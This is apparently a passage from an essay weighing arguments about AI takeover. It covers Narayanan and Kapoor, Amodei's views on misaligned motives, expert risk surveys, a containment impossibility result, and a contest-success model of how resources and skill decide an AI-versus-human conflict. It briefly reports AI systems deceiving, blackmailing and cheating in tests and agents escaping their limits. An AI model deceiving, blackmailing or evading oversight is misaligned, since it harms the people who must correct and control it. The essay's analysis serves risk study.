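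Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, and they describe their view as both a prediction and a recommendation. This makes it less reassuring, because external limits protect people only while people maintain them, and OpenAI's limits on its own agents failed for weeks in 2026. *AI is not normal technology* also argues that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, or that it can be controlled without technical breakthroughs.

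One of their predictions was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI system has since raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction.

Their essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after it. Their argument therefore can't rule out a takeover in the more distant future.

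Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that institutions matter more than the intelligence of any single machine, but they disagree about how competition will affect those institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to cut supervision to save money. Evidence about what companies will do would be more useful than another argument about superintelligence. If insurers and courts make careless companies pay for accidents, supervision may be worth its cost, as safety has been for airlines.

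### Between impossible and inevitable

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes AI takeover seriously but calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as people. He believes it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He therefore accepts something close to the contest claim as a matter of probability, and most of his doubts are about motives.

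Amodei rejects two opposite views about those motives. The first is that a machine trained to follow instructions could no more turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner could. He answers that AI systems have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. The second is that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because power helps with almost every task. He thinks people who hold this view mistake a loose argument about incentives for a proof. To him, Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow goal.

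Amodei concludes that misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims its makers didn't intend, is not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". He still considers it a real risk, because training can go wrong in many ways. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, take a moral principle to a murderous extreme, or decide that it is in a video game where it has to defeat everyone else. None of these requires the AI to reason that power would help it reach its goals, so a takeover attempt could happen even if the motive claim were false.

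His company sells AI, so he has an interest in rejecting the view that building it must end in disaster. His criticism also doesn't apply to many pessimists. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 60% could agree that it isn't inevitable and still want the companies to stop.

### What experts believe

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran one of the largest surveys of how widely AI researchers share these worries. Katja Grace, who questioned whether AI systems will behave like maximisers, led the survey. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had published at leading AI conferences or journals.

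The survey put slightly different questions to different random groups. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was about 16%. Another group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome. Their median was 10% and the mean was about 19%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

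In both groups, a minority gave very high figures, which pulled the mean well above the median. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

Experienced forecasters tend to give lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, was 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

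In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published by Severin Field in 2025, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. So many experts worry about AI without knowing one of the main arguments for worrying, and others may dismiss the worry without knowing that argument.

These surveys are good evidence that concern is common among experts, but poor evidence about whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 50%. Respondents can't check their estimates against experience, as weather forecasters can, because nobody has observed how often a more intelligent machine takes over a civilisation. People who answer may also worry more, or less, than those who don't.

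### Two bad inferences

Showing that no law makes the more intelligent dominate doesn't remove the danger of an AI takeover, though critics who show this sometimes write as if it did. An engineer couldn't get a bridge approved just by showing that no law of physics makes its collapse inevitable. Small risks can also add up over time. If the chance of a takeover were 1% a year, the chance over 50 years would be almost 40%.

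The opposite mistake is to argue that advanced AI will end in disaster because nobody can prove it safe. People can make this mistake when they read a mathematical result about containing AI that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could give it any harmless calculation with a harmful instruction added at the end. The combined program would do harm only if the calculation finished, so the checker could also determine whether any given calculation ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

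The result is correct, but people don't need a checker that works on every program. Programmers can often prove that a particular calculation will finish, and they can refuse to run a program they can't check. Large AI systems are very hard to check in this way. That is a good reason for caution, but we can't infer from it what those systems will do.

Who should bear the burden of proof is a separate question. Many governments require a drug company to show that a medicine is reasonably safe before selling it, and they could require the same of AI companies. The rule for drugs makes sense because some untested drugs are dangerous, and it doesn't imply that all of them are.

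No law guarantees that people will stay in control, either. At present they own the power stations, command the armies and write the laws companies have to obey. They have also been lucky that the AI systems that misbehaved in 2026 had poor judgement. All of this could change, and people could make some of the changes themselves because they expect to profit.

### When a tendency is nearly certain

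A large enough gap in intelligence might make the absence of a law irrelevant in practice, as it does in chess. The program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after less than a day of training. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together against AlphaZero, with a whole day to choose each move. Its author would bet a lifetime's savings on AlphaZero, even though no strict law guarantees that it would win.

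In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a careful child who knows the right replies can draw every game, even against an opponent a million times more intelligent, because the game leaves no room for better play. How much a gap in intelligence matters therefore depends on how much a contest rewards extra skill. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting elections is more like noughts and crosses than chess, since good forecasters with simple tools may already be close to the best possible result. There is probably much more room for improvement in designing weapons or finding flaws in software.

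Starting resources matter too. The contest success function from the economics of conflict can show how the two combine. Suppose that an AI system has a fraction $R$ of the resources that people have, that each unit is $b$ times as effective in its hands, and that both sides put everything into the fight. With decisiveness $m$, its chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{(bR)^m}{1+(bR)^m}.$$

If the AI system starts with a thousandth of what people have, its chances are as follows.

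| How effectively it uses each unit | $m = 1$ | $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as well as people | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 times as well | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 times as well | 99% | 99.9999% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out surprise, secrecy and everything else about how the fight would go. Still, they show that the more intelligent side can be almost sure to lose if it has few resources and only a modest advantage in skill, and almost sure to win if that advantage is large enough.

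People can also give an AI system resources before any fight begins. If they had given it as much as they kept, a tenfold advantage in skill would give it a 91% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, and 99.9% when $m$ is 3. People can't easily control how intelligent a competitor's AI will be, but they have more control over how many factories, weapons and bank accounts they connect to their own.

Having more AI systems could raise or lower the risk of a takeover. More systems mean more chances for something to go wrong. If 20 systems each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. But having several systems of similar ability would make it harder for any one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and people could use some to watch the others.

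Rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of those systems are on people's side. Gorillas, for example, have gained very little from centuries of competition between human nations.
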